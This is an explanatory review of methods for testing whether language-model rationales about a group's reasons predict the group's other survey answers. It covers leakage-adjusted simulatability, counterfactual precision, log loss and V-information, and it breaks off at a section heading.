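# Testing whether a model's account of a group's reasons predicts the group's other answers

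## What the test asks and how it is scored

Researchers use large language models to simulate how people answer surveys. Given a description of a group, such as Americans over 65, a model can estimate how the group's members would answer a poll question and write a paragraph explaining their opinion. These paragraphs tend to read well whether or not they are right.

A better check is whether the paragraph helps a reader predict the group's other opinions, since someone who knows why a group holds one opinion should predict its others more accurately than someone who doesn't. The test uses two language models. The generator writes a *rationale*, a short text giving the reasons why a person or group holds an opinion. The predictor reads the rationale and predicts the group's answers to questions that the generator did not use to write it. In some experiments, a person takes the predictor's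 place.

### Matching a group's answers and knowing its reasons

Much of the research on simulated opinion has a different aim, which is to match frequencies. If 70% of a group agrees with a statement, the simulator should put a probability of 70% on "agree". Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the goal as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

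where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer and $g$ a group, $P_M$ is the model's probability and $P_H$ the share of real people who chose that answer. Developers can train for this directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, show a model many pairs of a group and a question and adjust it until its probabilities move towards the surveyed shares. That is useful to a pollster who wants to try out a questionnaire before paying for fieldwork. Nothing in the procedure calls for a reason, though. A big enough table of old poll results could do the same job.

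Matching shares can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other preferring option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly forecasts 50% for the whole population. Reporting each group separately would expose that mistake, but a similar one can go unnoticed within a single group when there is more than one question. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, give the example of life satisfaction and happiness, which people often report together. A simulator that handles the two questions separately can correctly predict the proportion of people reporting each while pairing the answers at random. For this reason, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, call agreement on isolated questions "a low bar for success".

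People can give the same answer for different reasons. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) give the example of shoppers rating a new sunscreen. One shopper gives it a low rating because it costs too much, another because she doubts the claims on the label, and a third because the texture is wrong for daily use. A simulator can output the correct rating but attach the wrong reason to it, and checking only the ratings would not catch the error.

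An opinion survey offers the same kind of case. Suppose that 70% of a group would not want to apply for a job where a computer program picks the hires. They might think a program misses qualities that an interviewer would notice, or they might dislike companies gathering data about them. A simulator that puts 70% on "would not apply" is correct either way. In 2017, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people whether they would feel better or worse about such programs if these also used public data on each candidate, such as social media posts. People who worry that the program knows too little about the applicant might feel somewhat better, while people who worry about data collection should feel worse. The two explanations fit the original answer equally well but predict opposite answers to the new question, so the group's answers to it can distinguish between them.

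### The design in steps

In its basic form the test runs as follows.

1. The researcher chooses a group whose members have answered a survey and divides the questions into two sets. The answers to one set, the *seed answers*, go to the generator. The other set supplies the *held-out questions*, whose answers neither model sees.
2. The generator reads the seed answers and writes a rationale.
3. The researcher hides everything else. In this *rationale-only condition* the predictor sees the rationale and one new question, without the group's name and without the seed answers.
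4. The predictor gives a probability for each of the available answers.
5. The researcher scores those probabilities against the survey, and compares the score with what the same predictor achieves when it has no rationale at all.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. A predictor given the word "Republicans" can rely on what it learned about Republicans in training, and its success then reveals little about the rationale. A predictor given the seed answers can extrapolate from them directly. Even with both removed, the rationale may hint at the group's identity by mentioning churchgoing in the rural South, or state an opinion that a held-out question covers in slightly different words. This is called *leakage*, where the rationale helps by revealing the group's identity or the answer rather than by stating reasons that carry over to new questions. Careful experiments add control arms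 to estimate how much of the predictor's success comes from leakage. The choice of held-out questions also matters. Going from one gun-control question to another is easy, so success there is weaker evidence than success in going from gun control to, say, data privacy.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, built a working version of this design for individuals. Their generator reads some of one person's ratings and writes a description of the values behind them, and a predictor trained on other people's ratings uses that description to forecast the person's other ratings. The task is harder for a group in one respect, because its members can answer the same question differently. A group that splits 70 to 30 contains at least two camps, each with its own reasons, and a rationale that explains only the majority gives the predictor no grounds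 for expecting the other 30%. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that demographic labels identify whom a survey should count but do not explain why any particular member holds a belief.

No study seems to have run the whole design on groups and also checked the same rationales against members' own words. Researchers have run parts of the design, often on individuals and with models from 2023 and 2024.

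### Why a rationale that predicts is a compressed model

Sorensen and colleagues describe their profiles as a way to "compress" what a person's ratings contain, and an account of a group's reasons can compress the group's answers in the same way. If a predictor can read a paragraph in place of a long table of answers to a hundred poll questions and recover a fair part of the table, the paragraph holds much of the same information in far less space. The paragraph should also yield forecasts for questions nobody has yet put to the group, which the table cannot do by itself. A text that only restated the seed answers in prose would also be short, but it would help a predictor much less with questions on another subject.

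How well a short rationale predicts a group's other answers depends on the predictor using it. A predictor can use "They distrust large companies" to forecast answers about hiring software or targeted advertising only because it has already learned how such distrust usually shows up. A weaker predictor would make less accurate forecasts from the same sentence. Because a good score depends on both the rationale and the predictor, researchers define *usable information* relative to a given predictor, as the amount by which a description lowers that predictor's error on held-out answers.

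The score cannot establish whether a rationale is true. A rationale may predict well without naming the actual cause of anybody's opinion, since an inaccurate stereotype of people's motives can still correlate with their answers. Pandey and Jajoo's respondents rated each product before explaining their rating, so the two researchers treat the stated reasons as useful for prediction and do not claim that the reasons produced the ratings. A true rationale may also predict badly. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political opinions constrain one another only weakly, and that tighter links occur mainly among the politically engaged. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) applies this argument to simulated publics. If Converse was right, a person can have a good reason for one view that bears on hardly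 any of their others, and no generated text could overcome this limit.

### The survey data

Most experiments of this kind take their questions from OpinionQA, a dataset introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls conducted between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns and abortion to automation, privacy and family life. The answers come from a panel of roughly 10,000 adults across the United States whom Pew surveys repeatedly. Pew selects the members at random and does not accept volunteers (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel*).

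The dataset suits the test because each poll typically put about a hundred questions to several thousand people, so a researcher can take seed answers and held-out answers from the same respondents. Each respondent's record also includes demographic details such as age, education, religion, income and party. Santurkar and colleagues used these details to form 60 groups and computed the share of each group choosing each answer, using Pew's weights to correct for people whom the sample over- or under-represents. They also picked out 500 questions on which groups often disagree. Some later researchers, including Suh and colleagues, use the name OpinionQA for this subset alone, so the dataset appears in the literature with two quite different sizes.

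OpinionQA covers only the United States, and its newest answers date from 2021. A bigger gap here is that it contains hardly any reasons. Santurkar and colleagues wanted every question to stand alone, so they dropped items whose wording depended on an earlier reply, including follow-ups that began "Is this because". OpinionQA can therefore show whether a rationale helps predict the group's other answers, but not whether group members would recognise the rationale as theirs. A companion test checks this by comparing the generated text with justifications that real members wrote, usually after sorting both with a coding scheme such as moral foundations. That test needs data such as the survey behind *PrimeX* (2025), which asked respondents to explain an answer in two to four sentences.

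### Accuracy and log loss

The simplest score is *accuracy*. For an individual, it is the proportion of held-out questions on which the person gave the answer the predictor rated most probable. For a group, it is the proportion on which the predictor's top answer is the group's most common answer. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it ignores everything in the forecast except which answer ranks first, so 51% on "agree" counts the same as 99%.

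*Log loss* uses the whole forecast. If the predictor put probability $p$ on the answer a respondent gave, the loss for that answer is $-\ln p$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A lower loss is better. The loss is 0 when $p$ is 1 and 0.693 when $p$ is one half, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

Take a group in which 70% agree with a statement and 30% disagree, and three forecasts of the share who agree.

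| Forecast for "agree" | Loss when a member agrees | Loss when a member disagrees | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

The average weights the two middle columns by how often each case occurs. For the last row, that is 0.7 × 0.1054 + 0.3 × 2.3026 = 0.765. The 90% forecast ties with the 70% forecast on accuracy because both pick the majority answer. On log loss, it is worse than an even split, the forecast of someone who knows nothing about the question, because it gains a little on each of the seven members in ten who agree but loses heavily on the other three. With this group, any forecast above about 86% has a worse log loss than an even split.

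This matters especially for rationales, because a predictor given a hundred words in favour of a view may well predict that nearly everyone in the group shares it. Its accuracy could then improve while its log loss gets worse, and a study that reported only accuracy would count the rationale as helpful.

The 0.611 in the middle row is the lowest average loss possible for a forecaster who knows only that a respondent belongs to this group, because its members give different answers. A description of one particular member could lower the loss by indicating which side that person is on. As Huang and colleagues note, expected log loss is the entropy of the human answers, here 0.611, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true shares. The divergence is 0.082 nats for the even split and 0.154 for the 90% forecast, and a better forecast of the group's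 shares can reduce only this part.

How much a rationale can improve a forecast depends on the forecast it is compared with. A predictor without a rationale seldom starts from an even split, since it usually has some information about what the general public thinks. If 65% of the public agrees with the statement and the predictor forecasts 65% for our group, its average loss is 0.616 nats, and a perfect rationale could lower that by less than 0.006. If only 40% of the public agrees and the predictor forecasts 40%, a perfect rationale lowers the loss by 0.184. Questions on which groups disagree are therefore much better for this test, and a small average gain over a whole survey may only mean that most of its questions left little room for improvement.

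Log loss ignores the order of the answers. When everybody in a group says "a great deal", a forecast that leans towards "a fair amount" is surely less wrong than one that leans towards "not at all", yet both can have the same log loss. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the forecast's probability would have to move along the scale to match the real distribution. Suh and colleagues use it too, and add a check that would be useful for any of these scores. They draw repeated samples from the human respondents and measure how far the samples differ from the full survey, to estimate the error from polling a limited number of people. This error is likely to be larger when a poll reached fewer members of a group, and it is not reasonable to expect a forecast's error to be below it.

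## Explanations of a model's own answers

The test grew out of research in which a language model answers a question and gives a reason, and a predictor uses that reason to forecast the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", it is right, but its explanation gave the reader a wrong idea of how it decides. This research measures *simulatability*, the extent to which an observer can predict a model's outputs.

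### Explanations that give the answer away

Until about 2020, researchers mostly judged a model's explanations by how closely they resembled explanations that people had written, often by counting shared phrases. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, pointed out that this can reward explanations that don't show why the model chose its answer. If the correct answer is A and the model picks B, an explanation that argues for A will look more like the human one. They proposed measuring whether the explanation helps a predictor guess the model's answer.

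Hase and colleagues' predictor had to guess the answer to the same question that the explanation was about, so an explanation ending "and therefore B" made the task trivial. They used T5, a small language model, as the predictor and estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time in a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to know what the rest of the text contributes, though they do not regard a leaking explanation as a bad one, since people normally mention their conclusion when they explain it.

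Their score requires three guesses at each answer. The predictor guesses once from the question alone, once from the explanation alone and once from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct guess, the item goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the non-leaking group. Within each group, the researchers compute how much the explanation improves on the question alone, and they average the two results with equal weight:

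$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the question, $\hat e_i$ the explanation and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \mid \cdot]$ equals 1 if the predictor correctly predicts the model's answer from whatever follows the bar, and 0 otherwise. The label $k_i$ is 1 for a leaking item and 0 for a non-leaking one, and $n_k$ is the number of items with label $k$.

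Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. On those 900 items, the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 98%, a gain of 28 points. On the other 100, they lower it from 70% to 55%, a loss of 15 points. The simple average over all 1,000 items is a gain of 23.7 points. The adjusted score is only (28 − 15) / 2 = 6.5 points, because it gives the two groups equal weight.

The adjustment changed the ranking. On the common-sense questions, the predictor was right 90.1% of the time with human explanations and 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations, so the model seemed to do slightly better. After adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not follow the adjusted score. Whether an explanation leaked the answer predicted their ratings best.

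The method depends on the predictor, T5, recognising when an explanation leaks the answer. Three of the researchers did the predictor's task themselves on 600 items and found that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 had classed as non-leaking did leak. Giving the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight is also a drawback when nearly all explanations leak, because half the score then depends on a small number of items.

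### Predicting answers to other questions

Chen and colleagues dealt with leakage by having a predictor read the explanation of one answer and forecast the model's answers to different inputs, called *counterfactuals*. An explanation can state its own conclusion outright without automatically revealing the model's answers to the other inputs.

In Chen and colleagues' notation, a model given an input $x$ produces an output $o_x$ and an explanation $e_x$. From these the reader forms a mental model $h_{e_x}$, which assigns to any other input $x'$ the output the reader now expects. For many inputs the explanation supports no expectation, and Chen and colleagues call such an input *unsimulatable* and write $h_{e_x}(x') = \bot$. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores, but "omnivores can eat meat" leaves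 that question unsimulatable. The human predictors had to judge what the explanation implied, using common sense to fill any gaps, rather than guess what a language model would be likely to say.

To test an explanation, the researchers had language models write several counterfactuals for it, ten each in the case of factual questions. They discarded the unsimulatable ones and computed two scores on the remaining set $C^*$:

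$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of } x' \text{ in } C^* \text{ with } o_{x'} = h_{e_x}(x')}{\text{number of } x' \text{ in } C^*}, \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over pairs in } C^*.$$

*Precision* is the share of counterfactuals on which the model does what the reader expects. *Generality* measures how varied those counterfactuals are. It uses the similarity $\alpha$ between two questions, such as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two.

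In one of their real cases, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader will therefore expect it to answer "yes" to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but it answered "no". We can add three invented counterfactuals to this real one.

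- "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" The reader expects "yes".
- "Do restaurants in Rabat often serve ham?" The reader expects "no".
- "Is Casablanca older than Rabat?" The explanation implies nothing, so the researcher drops this one.

If GPT-4 answers only the first two questions as expected, precision is 2/3. The pork belly and pepperoni questions share three of their six distinct content words, so their similarity is 0.5. Neither shares any with the Rabat question, so the average similarity over the three pairs is 0.17, and generality is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. Without the Rabat question, generality would be only 0.5, because the other two both ask about finding a pork product in Casablanca.

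On factual yes-or-no questions, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% with human predictors. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people had preferred, precision was 85% to 93% with GPT-4 as the predictor. Chen and colleagues consider this low because there were only two possible answers. To check the method, they also made the model argue for the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the score does separate good explanations from bad ones.

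People's ratings of an explanation's factual correctness and coherence were almost uncorrelated with its precision. The correlation was 0.01, compared with 0.39 between one rater and another, so noise in the ratings alone cannot explain the result. This is strong evidence against judging a rationale by reading it, at least for the models of 2023. Generality was also unrelated to precision, so an explanation that covers many questions may be wrong about a large share of them.

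### Predicting without the explanation, then with it

A precision of 80% does not show how much the explanation contributed, because the predictor might have reached 75% from the model's original answer and some general knowledge. Hase and colleagues subtracted such a baseline, but Chen and colleagues did not. Two studies from early 2026 restore it with a *two-phase protocol*. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and makes a forecast. It then sees the explanation as well and forecasts again. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's contribution.

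Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the protocol to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions described a case, such as a patient's test results, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the patient has heart disease. Where earlier researchers had language models invent the counterfactuals, Mayne and colleagues took most of theirs from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. They collected 7,000 pairs from seven datasets and averaged the results of five predictor models. Because a predictor that starts at 90% has less room to improve than one that starts at 60%, they divide the gain by the most it could have been:

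$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

Reading Qwen 3 32B's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, which closed 36% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap. But in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was misleading and all five predictors forecast the wrong answer after reading it.

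The results also varied widely by subject. Explanations closed 43% of the gap on diabetes diagnosis but only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and for some smaller models they made forecasts of the moral choices worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, so that driving on would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Of the seven datasets, the moral dilemmas are the most like an opinion survey, so the low figure suggests the method may not work as well for opinions.

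In the other study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave factual yes-or-no questions to three older models and asked 28 volunteers, as well as language models, to predict the three models' answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker predictor model by about 30 points and that of the stronger one by about 15. The volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions in each phase, that is about 14 more correct predictions, which may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

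Part of the contrast between people and models may come from the scoring. The volunteers had to guess every time, whereas Hong and Roth report a "guess rate" for the models, which suggests that the models could decline to answer. On one type of follow-up, the weaker model scored 40.5% without an explanation, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Some of its gain probably came from declining less often when it had an explanation. Still, the predictor models matched the volunteers' forecasts only about 60% of the time, so they were poor substitutes for the volunteers. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but their annotators had passed an entrance test and were judging what a text implied, which is a narrower task than guessing.

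The volunteers' notes suggest that they predicted the model's next answer well when its explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up, and badly when a vivid but irrelevant detail caught their attention. The effect of explanations on the volunteers' predictions also varied with how researchers constructed the follow-ups, from a gain of 6 points on questions with added background facts to a loss of 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5.

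### Which explanations help

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same two researchers (Hong and Roth, 2026) later compared different kinds of explanation on the same questions. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and each question had a follow-up about the same passage. GPT-5-mini predicted the models' answers to 1,204 follow-ups, first without an explanation and then with one.

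The model wrote some of the explanations itself, either as a justification after answering or as a *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Others were *feature attributions*, which identify the words or sentences that most influenced the answer. Software finds these by altering parts of the passage and observing how the answer changes. A fixed template then turns the result into English, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

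| What the predictor reads | Gain in exactly correct forecasts, in points (range over three models) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
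| Most influential words, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent rewriting was meant to convey the same evidence as the templates, but it helped far less than quoting only the key sentence. Readable prose gave no advantage, which fits the earlier finding about plausibility. Of these explanations, justifications written after the answer are the most similar to the rationales that a generator writes about a group, and they helped little.

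The large gain from chains of thought is harder to interpret, because leakage can return when both questions concern the same passage. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the chain of thought includes a remark that the passage does not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. The predictor can forecast that the model will decline to answer without any insight into how the model reasons. Hong and Roth also trained a small model on the explanations and found that only chains of thought consistently improved its forecasts, which they consider difficult to attribute to leakage alone. A more direct check would be to score separately the follow-ups that the explanation already answers, as Hase and colleagues did. The same check would suit a rationale about a group.

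Everything so far concerns answers chosen from a short list or copied from a passage. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to free text, whose exact wording nobody could predict. They break the explanation into units, such as "mention the key event" and "include a quotation". A new input counts as simulatable if it contains something that corresponds to every unit, and precision is the share of units that appear in the model's output.

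With GPT-4 Turbo and human annotators, precision was between 81% and 89% for news summaries and between 51% and 59% for medical advice. A small change in a patient's account can completely alter the right advice, whereas most news stories can be summarized in much the same way. The procedure also worked less well on the medical texts. The annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo had correctly divided only 57% of the medical explanations into units, compared with 96% of the news explanations. The scores for summaries may also overstate how informative the explanations were. Most readers would expect a news summary to mention the main event without being told, and the study had no arm without explanations to measure how much such expectations contributed to precision.

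### From a model to a group of people

Unsimulatable questions are a bigger problem with a group than with a model, because a researcher can write new questions for a model to suit each explanation, while a group has answered only the questions in the poll. Even when language models wrote follow-ups specifically for each explanation, Chen and colleagues found that only 59% of those about factual questions were simulatable. The share is likely to be lower for poll questions that nobody chose with the rationale in mind. If the researcher drops the questions on which the rationale has no bearing, a narrow rationale can score very well. If the researcher keeps them, a predictor should fall back on the forecast it would have made without the rationale, and the average gain shrinks. The researcher can avoid choosing between these methods by reporting both figures, along with the number of questions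 dropped.

Mayne and colleagues kept their counterfactuals close to the original question because a distant one tests what the predictor knows about the model's other beliefs. The same problem arises with people. If a held-out question is far from the seed questions, a wrong forecast could come from a flaw in either the rationale or the predictor.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not draw conclusions from a single run, because a model can give a different answer and explanation when asked the same question again. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this inconsistency matters by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have closed 78% of the gap for one model and 91% for the other, so inconsistency accounted for a minority of the errors. A model's varying answers are mostly noise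 to average out, but disagreement within a group is part of what the rationale should explain, so the score has to compare the forecast with the share of the group that gave each answer.

Finally, a model that explains a group's reasons is not explaining its own answers. Mayne and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements closed 28% to 33% of the gap, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations, so about nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on a model having special access to its own reasoning. In the experiment with Wikipedia passages, a chain of thought from Llama 3 improved forecasts of Llama 3's own answers by 24 points and forecasts of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points.

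These results are encouraging because they show that an outsider's explanation can be nearly as useful as the subject's own. But language models learn from much the same text and probably make many similar judgements, so a model may explain another model's answers better than it would explain those of a group of people, such as retired farmers.

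## Value profiles inferred from a person's ratings

In Sorensen and colleagues' experiment on individuals, the rationale is a *value profile*, a list of values and beliefs that could account for a person's ratings. A profile has to fit all the seed answers, which makes it closer to an account of a group's reasons than a model's explanation of a single answer. Most of the profiles in this experiment, however, describe one person.

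### From ratings to a profile and back

The generator is prompted, without any training, to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater may have. The prompt allows speculation and specifies general beliefs that would apply in other situations. From one person's answers to a political survey, Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred, among other things, a distrust of power and institutions, socially liberal views, support for voting access and a lack of confidence in the voting system.

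The predictor needs training, so Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on examples that each contained a profile, a question and the person's answer. They did not train the generator, partly to keep its profiles readable. Training the two models together could turn a phrase like "values honesty" into a code for some pattern of answers unrelated to honesty.

The researchers trained the predictor on half of the people and tested it on the other half, repeating this with five random divisions. They also split each person's ratings at random into seed answers and held-out answers, with at least two of each. For comparison, they trained the same model with no information about the person, with the person's demographic details, and with the seed answers themselves.

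| Dataset | What the raters judged | Options | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Political questions (US) | 2–6 | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether a comment is toxic | 2 | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Whether a conversation is toxic | 3 | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 3 | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Political statements (UK) | 7 | 259 | 3,100 |
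| Prism | Which chatbot reply is better | 2 | 1,400 | 8,000 |

The last two datasets are small enough to make the results noisy, so Sorensen and colleagues rely mainly on the first four. ValuePrism is unusual because each "rater" is a value, right or duty, together with verdicts on various actions, rather than a person.

Sorensen and colleagues describe their OpinionQA data as wave 27, a 2017 poll about automation, but this is probably a labelling mistake. Santurkar and colleagues list wave 27 with 96 questions and 4,135 respondents. The data in the Sorensen paper match wave 92, a July 2021 poll on political views with 77 questions and 10,221 respondents. One of the paper's sample profiles also mentions disapproval of Joe Biden. The difference matters because a person's ideology probably predicts their answers about politics better than their answers about driverless cars.

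### Measuring usable information

The researchers measure usable information with *predictive V-information*, which extends a measure that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(D \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, D),$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, D) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f(x, d)(y)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Y$ is the answer and $D$ is the description of the person. $\mathcal V$ is the set of predictors considered, in this case the models that fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B could produce. The second line is the average log loss of the best predictor in that set, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the same quantity when the predictor gets no description. The researchers can't search the whole set, so they estimate each term by fine-tuning one predictor and measuring its log loss on the people in the test half.

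This invented example has three held-out answers from one person. The middle columns give the probability the predictor assigned to the answer the person chose.

| Predictor reads | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average loss (nats) | Usable information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50% | 40% | 60% | 0.707 | 0 |
| The profile | 70% | 60% | 50% | 0.520 | 0.187 |
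| The seed answers | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.415 | 0.292 |

The profile improves two forecasts and worsens the third. It contains 0.707 − 0.520 = 0.187 nats of usable information, and the seed answers contain 0.292 nats. The ratio, 0.187 / 0.292 = 64%, is the *share of information preserved*, which measures how well the profile compresses the answers.

V-information measures the information that a particular kind of predictor can use. A profile in a language the predictor can't read has no usable information. If the predictor is poor at drawing conclusions from the raw answers, a clear profile may have more usable information than they do, so the share preserved can exceed 100%. This can't happen with ordinary mutual information, which assumes an ideal reader, for whom a summary never contains more about a person than the answers it summarizes.

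The estimate can also be negative, because a fine-tuned predictor may have learned to rely on phrases that were informative only about the people in its training data. The best predictor in the set would ignore a useless profile and predict no worse than it would without one.

### How much the profiles preserved

On the four large datasets, Gemini's profiles preserved between 71% and 94% of the usable information in the raw answers.

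| Dataset | Loss with no description | Information in demographics | Information in Gemini's profile | Information in raw answers | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 0.852 | none collected | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

These are large shares of fairly small improvements. On OpinionQA, the profile raised the predictor's accuracy from 52.0% to 60.3%. The geometric mean of the probability the predictor gave to the person's real answer rose from about 37% to 42%, and the raw answers raised it only to 44%. The profile reduced the predictor's loss by 12% on OpinionQA, 11% on each of the two toxicity datasets and 34% on ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues treat the remaining loss as variation that knowing a person's values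 cannot reduce. That seems too strong, because a better profile or a better predictor might reduce it further.

On OpinionQA, the profile gave the predictor as much information as eight of the person's raw answers. The equivalent was between four and eight answers on the toxicity datasets and about sixteen on ValuePrism.

However, the comparison with raw answers gives the profiles an advantage. Sorensen and colleagues say that both start from the same ratings, but their generator received all the seed answers, while the predictor in the raw-answer condition received at most 32, or 16 on DICES. The OpinionQA respondents answered about 73 questions each, so the generator had more than 32 seed answers for over half of the respondents. The DICES raters gave about 400 ratings each, and an average profile drew on about 200 of them but still gave the predictor less information than 16 raw ratings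 did. The share of information preserved would probably be lower if the predictor received every answer that the generator did.

The results depended heavily on which model wrote the profiles. Sorensen and colleagues also had two smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, write profiles from the same ratings. On the hate-speech data, the 9B model's profiles preserved 18% of the information and the 27B model's preserved 33%, compared with 76% for Gemini's. On OpinionQA, the 27B model did as well as Gemini. On DICES, forecasts using either Gemma model's profiles were worse than forecasts using no description.

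Only Gemini's profiles help predict ratings, though a reader might also find Gemma 2 9B's plausible. The sample profiles suggest why. Gemma's profile of one DICES rater lists open-mindedness, respect for different viewpoints, kindness and empathy, which most people would claim for themselves. Gemini's profiles tend to describe how much offensive language the rater tolerates and whether the rater cares more about intent or impact. Raters differ on these points, which directly affect whether they call a conversation toxic.

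Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a value, right or duty, so the researchers can compare an inferred profile with the rater's true description, which is impossible with people. The predictor gained 0.358 nats from the true description, more than from 32 raw ratings. Gemini's inferred profile provided 80% as much, and adding it to the true description raised the total only to 0.361. Gemini had evidently recovered most of the useful information. Still, inferring one value from consistent verdicts is much easier than inferring the mixture of values that a real person holds.

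### Profiles compared with demographics

Five of the six datasets include demographic details, and on four of these the profiles were more informative than the demographics. The gap was wide on the two toxicity datasets, where demographics provided almost no information, and less certain on the two small datasets. On the fifth, OpinionQA, all the demographic details together provided 0.128 nats and the profile 0.117.

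Nearly all of that demographic information came from politics and religion. The respondent's self-described ideology alone provided 0.091 nats and party 0.069, while sex, race, region, education and income provided at most 0.004 each. Calling oneself "very conservative" already summarizes one's opinions, so falling slightly short in this comparison does not mean that a profile is less informative than age, sex and place.

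The two kinds of description overlap a good deal. With both, the predictor gained 0.158 nats, 0.030 more than with demographics alone. By this measure, about three quarters of the profile's information on OpinionQA duplicates the demographic details. For example, one of Gemini's profiles begins by listing "Conservative; Religious; Nationalistic; Traditionalist", from which a predictor can largely infer how the person votes.

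In a rationale-only test, some of this overlap would be leakage. Counting all of it as leakage would be too strict, because conservatism is a set of values as well as a label. But for someone who already knows a respondent's party, ideology and religion, 0.030 nats is a better estimate of what the profile adds than 0.117 is.

### Whether the predictor uses the words' plain meaning

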